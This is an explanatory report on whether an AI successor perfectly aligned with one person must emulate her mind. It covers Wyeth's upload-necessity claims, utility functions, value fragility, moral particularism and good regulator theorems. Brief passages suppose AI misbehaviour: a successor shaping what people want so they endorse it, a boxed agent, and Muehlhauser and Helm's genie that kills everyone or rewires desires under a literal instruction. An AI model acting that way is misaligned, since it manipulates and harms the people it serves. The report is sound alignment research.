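# Can a perfectly aligned successor to a human be built without emulating that human?

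## What exactly is being claimed?

People often choose someone to act for them. A woman who owns a bookshop might hire a manager, grant a power of attorney before an operation, or name an executor in her will. She can correct the manager, but the executor starts work after her death, so she picks someone who knows what she would want and who wants it done. Researchers in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people want) have a version of this problem in which the agent is a machine that is more capable than she is and can keep acting after she has lost the power to stop it.

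Some of them suspect she could fully trust only a copy of her own mind with the job. Such a copy is an emulation, a running process that reproduces her mind closely enough to think and choose as she would. Others think a formal specification, a mathematical definition of what the agent should prefer, could capture her values without anyone copying her. In this report, the woman is the original, and her successor is an agent that acts in her place and can keep acting after her control ends. By this definition, the executor is a successor but the shop manager is not.

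### Four claims about uploads

In September 2025 Cole Wyeth, a doctoral student in computer science at the University of Waterloo, argued for emulation in *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. He argues that someone could scan a person's brain and run the copy (informally, an "upload") faster than the original. The copy would be more intelligent than the person but would still care about the same family and the same unsolved problems, and probably about the person too. Wyeth regards this as proof that a smarter agent can share a weaker agent's values almost completely, and he hypothesizes that such uploads are essentially the only example.

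He breaks the hypothesis into claims of sufficiency (an emulation would be aligned with its original) and claims of necessity (nothing else would).

| Claim | Content | Wyeth's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Weak upload sufficiency | A typical emulation cares at least a little about its original | Confident; he has seen no solid argument against it |
| Strong upload sufficiency | Near-perfect alignment between emulation and original is possible, even with the emulation acting purely on what the original wanted before the upload | Approximately true of some people, not of all |
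| Weak upload necessity | For a typical person, a smarter aligned agent not built around an emulation of her is very hard to make in practice | Not stated separately |
| Strong upload necessity | No perfectly aligned successor is possible unless it is an emulation | "Reasonably plausible", with a decent chance of holding for nearly all humans |

Wyeth is more confident in necessity than in sufficiency, because no law of nature forces people to cooperate with their own copies. If strong necessity is true of a person and strong sufficiency is false, that person can have no perfectly aligned successor, emulated or otherwise.

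Wyeth doesn't offer any of this as settled. He warns readers that he will use his definitions loosely, applying claims worded for everyone to individual people, and he notes on his profile page that the discussion under his posts often changes his mind. He also leaves "successor" and "perfectly aligned" undefined, though much depends on what they mean.

Despite their names, neither necessity claim implies the other. If engineers can easily write a program whose values match the bookseller's except for a slight error about Sunday opening, weak necessity is false, but strong necessity may still be true because the program isn't *perfectly* aligned. If a correct formula for her values exists but nobody will ever find it, weak necessity may be true, while strong necessity is false in the mathematician's sense of "possible". The claims also differ in that weak necessity allows the successor to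 be an agent built around an emulation, whereas strong necessity, taken literally, requires the successor to be an emulation itself.

### Preferences and utility functions

Social scientists usually describe what an agent wants as an ordering of outcomes. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) uses A > B to mean that the agent prefers outcome A to outcome B. Suppose the bookseller is considering what might happen to her shop when she is gone: it stays open under its manager (A), the successor sells it and gives the money to her niece (B), or the town takes over the building for a library (C). She prefers A to B and B to C, so her ordering is A > B > C.

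A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes more preferred. Suppose hers gives 10 to A, 6 to B and 0 to C. The sizes of the numbers start to matter once the successor faces a risk. Suppose it can either sell today, which secures B, or hold out, which has even odds of leading to A or C. The standard rule is to multiply each outcome's number by its probability and add the results. Holding out comes to 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, which is less than 6, so the successor should sell. If B's number were 3 instead, her ranking would be the same, but the successor should hold out, because 5 is more than 3. Two successors could therefore rank all three outcomes as she does and still make opposite choices about selling her shop.

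This is one way in which utility functions are, as *Aligned with Whom?* puts it, more restrictive than orderings. Another is that some sets of preferences fit no utility function. If she preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A, A's utility would have to be greater than itself. The same paper cautions that postulating a utility function for a human risks oversimplifying her, since people pursue several aims whose influence on them changes.

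The three numbers above are a formal specification for a world with only three outcomes. A specification for the real world would have to cover outcomes the bookseller has never imagined, including some so strange that "shop" and "open" no longer mean quite what she meant by them.

### Scanned brains, learned models and consulted models

The word "emulation" has several meanings in this dispute. The oldest refers to a scanned brain. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) describe scanning a particular brain in detail and building a software model faithful enough to behave in essentially the same way. They distinguish emulation, which mimics the internal causal dynamics at some suitable level of description, from simulation, which mimics only the outward results.

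In their formal version, a system has a state x, which changes by a rule f in response to inputs I, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and it produces outputs O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with state X and rule F, simulates the first if, from nearly the same starting state and with the same inputs, it produces the same outputs within a tolerance. It emulates the first if F is also the same rule as f, once we relabel the states one for one. Brains are very likely chaotic, so even a superb copy would drift away from its original. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, which requires the copy's errors to be smaller than the brain's own noise and its history to be one the original might have had. So even a whole brain emulation need not make the same choice as the original every time. On a close call it might choose differently, as the original herself might on another day.

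In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) imagines a model in which a computational element duplicates the input and output of every neuron. He asks whether the result would be conscious and whether it would be the same person. Whether it would be a perfectly aligned successor is a separate question, since an executor can carry out someone's wishes without being that person. The question is clearest in his case of nondestructive uploading, where the scan leaves the brain intact and "BioDave" and "DigiDave" exist side by side. BioDave will naturally think of DigiDave as a copy with no claim to his friends or possessions, but he might still ask whether DigiDave would manage those possessions as he would.

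A learned emulation is a model trained on a person's behaviour, or on recordings of her brain, until it thinks as she does. It is doubtful that present methods can produce one. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary, which can reproduce her style and stated opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, the model will most likely make one up, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that there was none. A diary holds far too little information to determine the state of its writer's brain. Wyeth is hopeful about learned emulations in general, but warns that fine-tuning a large pretrained model on someone's data probably won't yield one that copes with new situations, and that prompting is worse. *Guardian Angels*, a less ambitious proposal from mid-2026, describes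 language models that try to emulate one user's values in order to amplify her. It expressly does not aim to replace her, so its product would be closer to the shop manager than to the executor.

Another case is a model that some other agent consults. Wyeth's example is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine helps a person while inferring what she wants from her behaviour. The machine might come to rely on an internal model of her for every decision. He predicts that in a successful scheme this model would over time become a full emulation, though it could perhaps omit details such as how she bends her wrist when she flosses.

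One commenter objected that any powerful, goal-directed program dealing with a person will end up modelling her, whether or not it is aligned with her. That seems right, and human con artists do the same. Wyeth replied that building a model of someone is different from using it as a core part of one's own decisions. A con artist uses his model of the victim to predict her and gets his aims from elsewhere, whereas Necessity is about agents that get their aims from the model.

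### What the successor has to match

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), a paper on training chat assistants, treats alignment as the degree of overlap between two agents' rankings of outcomes. An agent whose only desire is to see another's desires satisfied is maximally aligned with her, but it can still let her down if it is mistaken about the world or about what she wants. A perfectly aligned successor, as the term is used here, has to *choose* what her values favour in every situation, so it must know those values as well as be devoted to them. The paper leaves open how large the space of maximally aligned agents is. Strong upload necessity amounts to the claim that only emulations remain in that space once we also require this knowledge.

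*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024), a mathematical treatment of people who delegate to agents, defines two players as perfectly aligned if and only if their preferences are identical. Neither paper's definition refers to what goes on inside the agent. Anyone who claims that emulation is necessary would therefore have to show that no agent built differently could have the right preferences.

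"Identical" is also ambiguous, because some values are indexical, meaning that they refer to whoever holds them. Suppose the bookseller wants to be the one who proves a theorem. A successor with the same preference, word for word, wants to be the one who proves it, while a devoted successor wants her to prove it.

Perfect alignment also depends on which of the human's preferences count. Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) distinguishes doing what a person instructs, doing what she intends, and serving her desires or her values. For a successor, which will face situations that her instructions don't cover, "perfectly aligned" has at least three meanings that should be kept separate.

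On the simplest reading, the successor matches her present choices. This can't apply to every act, because an agent that plays better chess than she does has to play different moves. Instead, the successor has to favor the outcomes she would pick today if she knew the facts. An emulation does well on this reading because it picks mostly what she picks, but the reading also makes her blunders of taste part of the target. People click on links that do them no good, for example, and according to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), there is an emerging consensus that aligning a system with the preferences people reveal in their choices is not enough, because those preferences may be underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive (bent to fit what seemed available).

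Alternatively, the successor matches what the bookseller would choose after reflection, that is, after examining and revising her values until she endorses them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) gives a reason to look past her present choices, which is that people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, so a preference is evidence about those things and a poor target in itself. On this reading, an emulation of her as she is now might not be perfectly aligned with her, because it would start with her unexamined opinions and might not improve on them. A successor that started with the conclusions she would eventually reach would serve her better from the first day, though it wouldn't think as she does now. The claim that emulation is necessary then means that only an emulation of her mind could reach those conclusions or apply them.

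The remaining reading is that she would endorse the agent as her successor. This reading is the least closely tied to copying, since parents happily leave things to grown children who disagree with them about a great deal. Whether emulation is necessary then depends on the person. Wyeth writes that a model of himself becoming powerful would satisfy his values much more than an "external alien thing" rising to power could. Someone who cares only that things turn out well might readily endorse the alien thing. An agent can also influence whether people endorse it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that a test based on satisfying people's expressed preferences cannot distinguish a system that respects them from one that has shaped what they want. Her endorsement therefore counts only if the successor did not help bring it about.

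### When necessity is trivial

On the present-choices reading, a perfectly aligned successor is anything that always chooses as the human would. If an emulation is loosely defined as anything that does the same, then strong upload necessity is true by definition and gives an engineer no information about what to build.

Sandberg and Bostrom's distinction gives the claim some content. If an emulation must share the original's inner workings (the rule f) as well as its outputs, then strong necessity rules out a huge range of possible machines, and a single machine that chose correctly by other means would refute it.

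A lookup table is the crudest candidate. Suppose the bookseller receives one bit of information a second for an hour. There are 2^3600 possible sequences of bits, or about 10^1083. A table with one row for each sequence, listing what she would do next, would reproduce her choices exactly without any thinking. The table would be far too large to fit in the observable universe, and the obvious way to fill it in is to run her (or an emulation of her) through every row. It therefore refutes strong necessity if that means that no such object is even conceivable, but not if it means that nobody could construct a successor without an emulation somewhere in the process.

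Most people in the dispute mean something in between. An emulation should *think* as she does, at some level of detail, but it need not have a counterpart for each neuron. If a copy of the bookseller did its sums on a chip, where she counts on her fingers, it would surely still be an emulation of her. If it also replaced her way of weighing the niece against the shop with a short formula that always gave the same verdict she would, it is much less clear whether it would still be one. The two sides disagree about this second case, because a formal specification is an attempt at such a formula.

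### Impossible, or very hard

Strong necessity is a claim about what is possible, and weak necessity is a claim about engineering, so different evidence bears on them. One sound example would refute strong necessity, even if it were impractical to build. Proving strong necessity would take something like a mathematical proof, and Wyeth knows of no airtight mathematical argument in either direction. The record of failed attempts is some evidence for weak necessity, and a single lucky success wouldn't show that the task was easy.

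Wyeth mentions two possible counterexamples to the strong claim. The first is an altruist with no special concern for herself, who might do just as well with an emulation of a like-minded friend. He accepts this as a potential counterexample, though he suspects that any two altruists would build slightly different ideal worlds. She would not refute the version he leans towards, which says that emulation is necessary for *nearly* all humans. The second is a slightly smarter agent confined so tightly that agent and box together serve the user's goals without emulating her. He grants that this is in a sense a counterexample, but doubts that it matters in practice, because he finds it hard to imagine how anyone would verify that the agent was no smarter than expected. A simpler reply is that a boxed agent is not a successor, because its user remains in charge of the box.

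People who hope to avoid emulation have proposed other ways to build the successor. The original human could write down her values. In the version that Wei Dai, a longtime writer on decision theory, put to Wyeth, this would mean writing something like a utility function over sentences of formal set theory. A machine could instead infer her values from her behavior or from recordings of her brain. She could also specify her values by reference, by picking out a person or process and defining the values as whatever that person or process would conclude. Wyeth supposes that a "pointer to me" is probably a lot simpler than a model of him, but very difficult to construct.

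## Why might a person's values have to be run rather than written down?

In the discussion under Wyeth's essay *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, Dai asked him whether he thought the impossible step in a plan without emulation was turning a person's fuzzy preferences into well-defined ones or building a machine that could act on them. Wyeth chose the first. He replied that human values are complex as well as fuzzy, perhaps about as complex as the whole mind, and that "you pretty much have to execute the human's mind to evaluate their values exactly".

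Applied to the bookseller, the argument goes like this:

1. Her values are about as complex as her mind.
2. The only way to evaluate anything that complex exactly is to execute her mind.
3. A perfectly aligned successor has to evaluate her values exactly.
4. So a perfectly aligned successor executes her mind.

Wyeth hedges the first two premises and leaves the third unstated. The conclusion is slightly weaker than strong upload necessity, because a successor could run the person's mind as one component among many. It would still settle most of the dispute.

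Her values can hardly be more complex than her mind. Anyone with a full description of her mind could turn it into a description of her values by adding one line, "report what she would choose", at least if her values are tied to her present choices. But her values could be much simpler than her mind. Her mind also holds how to ride a bicycle and where every shelf in the stockroom is, and a successor could lack both and still want everything she wants. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, judged positions by some 8,000 features, but its aim of winning at chess takes only a few words to describe.

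People differ from Deep Blue in a way that supports Wyeth. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, points out in *Value is Fragile* that evolution made people want some things for their own sake that were once only means to reproduction. The bookseller wants to argue with customers about novels for its own sake, and would still want to if it lost her money. Nobody could work out wants like these from a short statement of their original purpose. Her values therefore plausibly have no simple form, but it is a guess that they are nearly as complex as her whole mind, since nobody has measured the complexity of either.

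### Length and running time

"Complex" can mean long to describe or slow to compute. The usual measure of description length is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the thing. *Complexity of value*, an entry in the Alignment Forum's reference pages, uses this measure to define the thesis that human values do not compress into a few simple rules.

The result of a short rule can take a very long time to compute. For example, a grid of squares can be filled in row by row, starting from a row with one black square and the rest white. In each new row, a square is black when exactly one of two things is true: the square above and to its left is black, or at least one of the squares directly above it and above to its right is black. Nobody knows how to find the colour of the middle square in the billionth row without working through the rows before it.

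A description can be long and still quick to consult. Suppose someone tosses a coin a billion times and writes down the results. Almost certainly, no program much shorter than the list could reproduce it, but anyone can find the result of toss 700,000,000 by turning to the right page.

If premise 1 is about length, premise 2 does not follow from it. Any successor that gets the bookseller's values exactly right would have to hold as much information as her mind does, but it could store that information in a table or an enormous formula without retracing any of her thoughts.

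Premise 1 could instead be a claim about time, that no method reaches her verdicts in fewer steps than her brain takes. The successor would then need at least as many steps as she does, but not necessarily the same ones. Two clerks can alphabetize a thousand books by different methods, one slotting each book into its place and the other sorting small piles and merging them. They might take equally long and finish with identical shelves, but their half-sorted shelves would look different along the way.

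Wyeth's argument depends on the claim that any procedure that gives a person's verdict in every situation must go through steps corresponding to that person's own. He has not proved this, though he would like to see a theorem that an aligned agent must contain a model of the person it serves.

It isn't even clear that the bookseller's verdicts take long to compute. You can add up the whole numbers from one to a billion without going through a billion steps, by multiplying a billion by a billion and one and halving the result. Many of her verdicts have shortcuts too. For example, her manager can tell without simulating her that she wouldn't want him to burn down the shop.

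The case for running her is stronger when a verdict depends on years of reflection, in which each change of mind affects what she thinks about next. That reflection might work like the rows of squares, or it might work like a marble rolling in a bowl, where it's easy to predict where the marble will stop even though its path is hard to predict. Wyeth is unsure whether a person's values always settle in the same place, and guesses that it depends on her surroundings. If they don't, running her once finds only one of the places where they might have settled.

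The distinction between running values and writing them down is also less sharp than it sounds. An emulation stored on a disk is a written program, and a written formula does nothing until a machine applies it, so the two sides are arguing about which programs would work.

### How exact is "perfect"?

Premise 3 looks as if it follows from the definition of a perfectly aligned successor, but the definition asks only for the right *choices*, and an agent can choose correctly with slightly wrong numbers. Let U(x) be the true utility of option x to the bookseller and V(x) the successor's estimate, and suppose the estimate is never off by more than e. If a is her best option and the successor picks b, then V(b) is at least V(a), and so

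U(b) ≥ V(b) − e ≥ V(a) − e ≥ U(a) − 2e.

The successor's choice is therefore never more than 2e worse for her than her best option. If her best option beats every other by more than 2e, the successor will pick it. In the earlier example, selling the shop at once was worth 6 to her and holding out was worth 5. A successor whose estimates for both were within 0.4 of the truth would always sell, because even in the worst case it would estimate 5.6 for selling and 5.4 for holding out.

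The remaining cases are near-ties, where the smallest error can tip the choice. A defender of premise 3 could say that a perfectly aligned successor must get these right too, because it has to choose correctly in *every* situation. But even a whole brain emulation can differ on close calls from the person it copies. If "perfect" allows errors no bigger than her own noise, it should allow them in an approximate specification too. If it allows no errors, the emulation also fails, and strong necessity is true only because nothing could be a perfectly aligned successor, which is no reason to prefer an emulation.

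Allowing a margin of error doesn't make the specification easy to write. The bound e has to hold for every option, including ones nobody has ever seen, and a capable successor will have many more of those than the bookseller did. The successor will also tend to pick the option with the highest estimate, so if the estimate for any option within its reach is far too high, it is likely to pick that one.

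### One missing value

Yudkowsky's examples show how large the error from a small omission could be. In *Value is Fragile* he imagines a mind with almost all of human value except boredom, the desire not to keep doing the same thing. It finds the best experience it can and replays it until the end of time. Another mind wants the feelings people enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real, so it feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either. He also describes the reverse, an agent that makes real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though he says he doesn't know whether such an agent is possible. He concludes that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless its goals come from human morals by "detailed reliable inheritance". *Complexity of value* compares this to dialling a friend's phone number with one wrong digit, which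 doesn't connect you to someone 90% similar to your friend.

This is a good argument against short formulas but a poor one for choosing emulation over other methods, because "detailed reliable inheritance" describes what must be passed on, not how. A long, accurate specification would pass on boredom, while an emulation with a fault in whatever part of the brain produces boredom would not. Yudkowsky's premise that the standard for a good future exists only in human brains implies that someone has to get it from there, but they might read or infer it instead of copying a brain.

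Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, start from much the same premise but recommend a kind of specification. They imagine a genie that will return in fifty years and enforce, literally and throughout the universe, whatever consistent moral principles its owner gives it. If told to maximize pleasure, it fills the universe with copies of the smallest mind that can feel pleasure. If told to minimize human suffering, it painlessly kills everyone. If told to satisfy human desires, it may rewire people until all they want is to lie quietly on the ground. They conclude that human values are hard to specify, but recommend looking to theories that define value by what people would prefer under ideal conditions. They evidently don't think complexity rules out every formal approach, though they don't compare this approach with emulation, which they leave out for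 lack of space.

Fragility does give emulation one practical advantage. A person listing her values has to notice each one, and she could easily forget boredom because she has never met anyone without it. Someone who copies her brain accurately doesn't need to know which parts matter. This supports weak necessity, but it doesn't show that a complete list is impossible.

Yudkowsky also writes about values that most people share, whereas Wyeth rejects the idea of "human values" and wants only to align one agent with one person. If nearly everyone feels boredom, the successor could learn it from almost anybody. It would need the bookseller only for the values peculiar to her.

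### What a rulebook leaves out

A longer list would not help if ethics can't be written as rules. McDowell argues in *Virtue and Reason* (1979) that it can't. A kind person reliably notices when a situation calls for kindness, and McDowell treats this sensitivity as a sort of perception. However carefully she tried to put this sensitivity into rules, she would keep meeting cases where applying them mechanically seemed wrong to her, even though she hadn't changed her mind.

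Suppose a woman is about to leave for a party when she learns that a friend is in trouble, and she stays to comfort him. "Friends before parties" is a decent rule, but it fails if the friend is in trouble every Friday, or if the party is her daughter's wedding. McDowell argues that she sees one fact about the situation as the one that matters, and that no ranking of her concerns made in advance could determine which fact that will be.

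McDowell argues that a person's moral judgements can follow no rule, not even one she can't put into words, without being arbitrary. He uses Wittgenstein's example of a pupil who is told to keep adding 2, reaches 1000 and continues with 1004 and 1008, convinced that he is doing the same thing as before. Nothing in the pupil's earlier work ruled this out. McDowell thinks that even in arithmetic, where there is a rule to state, people continue the series alike because they share human interests and responses. Shared responses can likewise keep moral judgements from being arbitrary where there is no rule. He adds that children learn kindness from a handful of examples, which is remarkable enough without supposing that each of them has guessed a universal formula no adult can state.

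Philosophers now call the more general version of this view moral particularism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Moral Particularism*, particularists regard moral principles as "at best crutches" that a morally sensitive person wouldn't need.

Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000) argue in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* that wrong acts have a pattern in common. They describe someone whose verdict changes as she learns more facts about an act. She judges it wrong when she hears that it broke a promise, right when she hears that it saved a life, and wrong again when she hears that it cost many more lives. Tsu (2012) sets out their argument in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* before criticizing it. People learn a concept such as "wrong" or "game" from finitely many cases but can apply it to new ones. Jackson, Pettit and Smith say the best explanation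 is that the cases share a pattern, which the learner has picked up. The pattern may be enormously complicated, and it may be a list of alternatives, so that every game has feature F1, F2 or F3 even though no single feature belongs to them all. If wrong acts had no pattern at all, they argue, it would be incredible that people apply the word so consistently.

Tsu replies that if the pattern were simple enough to learn, someone ought to have stated it by now, but nobody has managed it even for "game". He adds that people may learn from typical examples instead of a shared pattern, which would explain why they recognize a robin as a bird faster than a penguin. The reply most relevant to the bookseller draws on McDowell and suggests that the acts may have nothing in common except how people respond to them. A Chinese person who sees an elderly man dancing in a colourful costume in front of his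 even older parents may recognize filial piety. A foreigner could watch the dance several times, notice everything the performances have in common, and still not understand why it counts as filial piety.

If this is right, there is still a finite pattern, because the people responding have finite brains. The pattern is the set of acts that would draw this response from brains like theirs. Jackson, Pettit and Smith would then be right that there is a pattern, but the only known way to state it includes a description of the people responding, and applying it to a new act means working out how they would respond. This comes closer to supporting Wyeth than anything else in the debate.

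McDowell's argument still doesn't show that a successor has to emulate the bookseller. It concerns principles that a person could state and reason from, and McDowell allows that a scientist might predict someone's behaviour from a physiological mechanism. He adds that such a mechanism could produce the right answers while the person felt that mere habit had replaced her reason, but a successor only has to choose correctly. A program can also work without stated principles or emulation. Engineers train face-recognition software on many labelled photographs, and nobody can state the rule it ends up using, yet it doesn't emulate the people who did the labelling. Such software makes odd mistakes on unusual pictures, so it doesn't prove that a perfect successor could work this way, but it does show that a program can apply a rule no one can write down without running a person. And since the responses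 McDowell appeals to are ones that people share, his argument suggests that the successor needs human sensibilities but gives no reason why they should be the bookseller's own.

### Altruists, parents and friends

People already serve each other's interests without emulating each other, and Wyeth discusses some of the obvious cases. He accepts the selfless altruist as a possible counterexample, and she is a stronger objection to the complexity argument than to his other reasons. If all she wants is for as many people as possible to get what they prefer, her values are far simpler than her mind, and premise 1 is false for her. Wyeth replied to Dai that even very committed utilitarians care at least a little extra about themselves and the people close to them, and that including this makes their values drastically more complex.

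This is probably true of most people who call themselves altruists. Few of them would be happy with the universe that Muehlhauser and Helm's genie would make from their principles, which suggests that the principles leave out some of what they want. But caring about oneself makes the specification much longer only if it has to describe that self in full, and a definition that only identified the person might be short. An altruist who really would accept the genie's universe is still a counterexample.

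Wyeth doesn't think parents are truly aligned with their children. Much of their agreement comes from parents shaping what their children want, by methods he thinks would make most of us uncomfortable if we looked closely, and from children wanting their parents' approval. He is right not to count agreement produced this way, since an agent could match anybody's values by changing them. But shaping and the desire for approval don't explain why parents care for a newborn, whom they haven't had time to shape and about whom there is little to model. Parents constantly overrule small children, so this care isn't perfect alignment and doesn't refute strong necessity. It is still evidence against the idea that a more capable agent can care about a weaker one only by modelling her in detail.

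Wyeth answers the objection about close friends by suggesting that the closeness of a friendship essentially *is* the detail in which the friends simulate each other, so friendship supports his view. People do choose executors who know them well, which gives his suggestion some support. But detailed knowledge and goodwill often go together because people spend time with those they like, and the knowledge can remain after the goodwill is gone. Two sisters who haven't spoken for ten years may still be able to finish each other's sentences, yet neither would trust the other with her will.

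Friends can also act well on each other's behalf with a very incomplete model. The bookseller's best friend needs her brain to run her own life, so she can't also keep a full copy of the bookseller in it. If she would still make a good executor, a partial model plus goodwill is enough to do that job well. Wyeth could answer that a good executor is not a perfect one, but that defends only strong necessity. The friend is still some evidence against weak necessity, because she suggests that alignment can survive a large loss of detail. The evidence is limited, since she is no smarter than the bookseller and they shared most of their values to begin with.

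### The lack of another plan

Wyeth also holds his view because he has never seen a convincing alignment plan other than uploading, although many clever people have tried to find one. He says it may just be impossible.

A long run of failures doesn't always mean that a problem is impossible. People tried to square the circle with ruler and compass for about two thousand years before Ferdinand von Lindemann proved in 1882 that it can't be done. Fermat's Last Theorem went unproved for more than 350 years, until Andrew Wiles proved it. Before either problem was settled, its record of failure would have looked much the same. Researchers have been trying to align machines for a few decades at most, so their failures are mainly evidence for weak necessity.

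How much they count depends on whether Wyeth judges every plan by the same standard. In a few sentences, he dismisses debate and scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people check other AI systems, and compares them to putting two superintelligences in a box. Uploading convinces him because a scanned copy would work in principle, though he acknowledges gaps in the plan. His own version, which he calls "a vague plan", would train a model from scratch on a person's actions and brain recordings. He says that the biggest obstacle is arranging the training so that the model has to predict only the person and not the world around her, and that he doesn't know how hard this would be.

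Dai doesn't offer a finished alternative either. He doesn't think anyone should currently try to write preferences over mathematical structures into an AI, and would prefer a pause of at least several decades while people work out how to do philosophy reliably. This supports Wyeth's claim that nobody has a good plan without emulation. But Dai also doubts that a model trained on a person in some situations will keep behaving like her in very different ones, which is the main technical hope behind learned emulation. He calls this a notorious problem in machine learning and has heard of little progress on it. Wyeth thinks the problem is tractable and that practice is improving fast. If Wyeth is right, the same progress would help people who want to avoid emulation, because a machine that generalized reliably could predict what the bookseller would want in a new situation without having to think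 like her.

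## Must an aligned agent contain a model of the person it serves?

Wyeth would like a theorem that an aligned agent must contain a model of its principal, the person it serves. In *Alignment as uploading with more steps* he says it could follow the pattern of the good regulator theorem, a result from 1970. He mentions one possible example, "Margins of Misalignment", joint work by Daniel Herrmann and B. A. Levinstein that Herrmann presented at ILIAD 2, an alignment conference. According to Wyeth, it contained a theorem of this style about choice behaviour. In September 2025 he described the work as unpublished, and he gave neither the theorem's assumptions nor its proof.

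### Four states of mind

A small example helps in judging such theorems. Suppose a customer offers £500 for a first edition that a bookseller keeps behind the counter. The bookseller is out, so her helper, a machine that knows her well, has to reply. She is in one of four states of mind.

| Her state of mind | What she would want the helper to do |
|---|---|
| Attached (the book was her mother's) | Refuse |
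| Holding out for a better price | Refuse |
| Short of money | Accept |
| Unsure what the book is worth | Have it valued |

A perfect helper has to distinguish only three classes among her four possible states here, because two of the states call for a refusal. If the four states are equally likely, it takes 2 bits to identify her state but only 1.5 bits on average to identify the right reply. A helper that stored only the right reply would serve her perfectly without knowing why she wanted to keep the book, which an emulation of her would know.

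### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, set out to show that nobody can control a system well without modelling it. In their set-up, a system produces events S, a regulator responds with events R, and S and R together determine an outcome Z. When a hunter shoots at a pheasant, for example, S covers the bird and the gun, R is what happens in the hunter's brain, and Z is a hit or a miss.

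Conant and Ashby count a regulator as successful if it makes the outcome Z as predictable as possible, which means minimizing the entropy H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z). Entropy is zero when the same outcome always occurs. They assume that the events in the system S have fixed probabilities, and they describe the regulator by the probability of each response given each event, which amounts to giving it perfect information about the system. To keep the proof short, they also assume that all the best regulators produce the same distribution of outcomes.

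The best regulators always produce the same outcome from a given event s. If one sometimes produced two, moving some probability from the rarer outcome to the more common one would make the distribution of outcomes more uneven and so lower its entropy, so the regulator could not have been one of the best. Several responses to s may produce the same outcome, but choosing among them at random adds complexity without lowering the entropy. The simplest of the best regulators therefore always gives the same response to s, which makes its responses a function of the system's events, R = h(S).

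In the theorem, "model" means only that function. The bookseller's helper has one, since it assigns a reply to each of her four states. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, objects that a regulator that merely copied its input would also qualify, and calls the title and summary of Conant and Ashby's paper perhaps the most misleading he has seen in mathematics. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, add that a regulator that gave the same response to everything would qualify too. Conant and Ashby admitted that one might seem able to make almost any such title true by adjusting the definitions, but thought their own definition picked out a case worth stating.

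A predictable outcome can also be a bad one. A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of Wentworth's post imagined streets that tend to fill with garbage. A regulator that did nothing could guarantee full streets, and so achieve lower entropy than one that fought the garbage and sometimes failed. Wentworth replied that one can define Z so that lowering its entropy amounts to raising expected utility, but agreed that the 1970 proof does not work with that definition. There is also evidence against the broad reading of the 1970 paper's title. *A “Good Regulator Theorem” for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) notes that artificial life research has produced many systems that perform tasks with apparently no model at all.

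### Wentworth's repair

Wentworth replaces entropy with expected utility and lets the regulator see only some evidence X about the system. The best response then depends on X only through P(S | X), the probabilities that the evidence gives to each possible state. A regulator that responds this way behaves as if it first worked out what to believe and then acted on it, but it might not really work that way inside. (Wentworth was unsure whether this step also holds for entropy. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* later proved a version for a regulator that has imperfect knowledge and minimizes entropy.)

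To ensure that the regulator contains a model, Wentworth has information arrive in two rounds. In the bookseller's case, the helper first reads years of her letters (X) and keeps a summary of them (M). It learns which question it has to answer (Y) only after that, and it replies using M and Y. Wentworth assumes that the helper replies optimally and keeps M as small as it can without making its replies worse. He also assumes that the questions are varied enough that whenever two sets of letters justify different beliefs about her, at least one question has a different best answer.

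Under these conditions M carries the same information as P(S | X). The smallest summary distinguishes two sets of letters exactly when some question needs different replies for them, and this happens exactly when they justify different beliefs about S.

The £500 offer alone does not provide enough variety, because the helper can treat "attached" and "holding out" as the same state. If another customer might offer £1,000, the helper has to distinguish all four states, because she would accept that offer if she were holding out and refuse it if she were attached.

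Wentworth's condition is even more demanding, because the helper may be uncertain. Suppose one set of letters makes it 70% likely that she is holding out and 30% likely that she is attached, while another makes it 75% and 25%. If a wrong sale hurts her as much as a right sale helps, the helper should accept £1,000 in both cases. If a wrong sale hurts her two and a half times as much, the helper should accept only when the chance that she is holding out is above 5/7, or about 71%, so it should refuse after the first set of letters and accept after the second. The questions must include enough cases like this that every difference in belief changes the right reply to at least one of them.

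This is a much better sense of "model", but M is only a set of beliefs about the bookseller. A doctor can be certain that a patient is in pain without being in pain. The conclusion also depends on memory being limited, since a helper with enough memory could keep all the letters and reread them for each question. Emulation requires a model that mirrors the person's structure. Wentworth told a reader that he was more interested in when a regulator's model mirrors the structure of a system, "not just its black-box functionality", and that the repair was a side project.

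### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

More recent theorems assume that an agent performs well and show how an outsider could recover a model from its choices alone. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that makes a decision to maximize a known utility function in an environment of variables that influence one another. Someone interferes with the variables, for example by forcing one to a particular value or adding noise to it, and tells the agent what has changed. Suppose the agent makes the best decision after every such change, including random mixtures of changes. They prove that, for almost all problems of this kind, its decisions determine the causal structure and probabilities of everything that influences the utility. The outsider finds these by adjusting the mixtures until the agent's decision flips.

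If the agent falls short of the best expected utility by a small amount δ, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to δ, and the outsider may miss some weak causal links. The proof covers only decisions that don't affect the variables. Richens and Everitt expect it can be extended, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper in which, according to its title, the result holds "even under mediation", meaning for decisions that do affect the variables.

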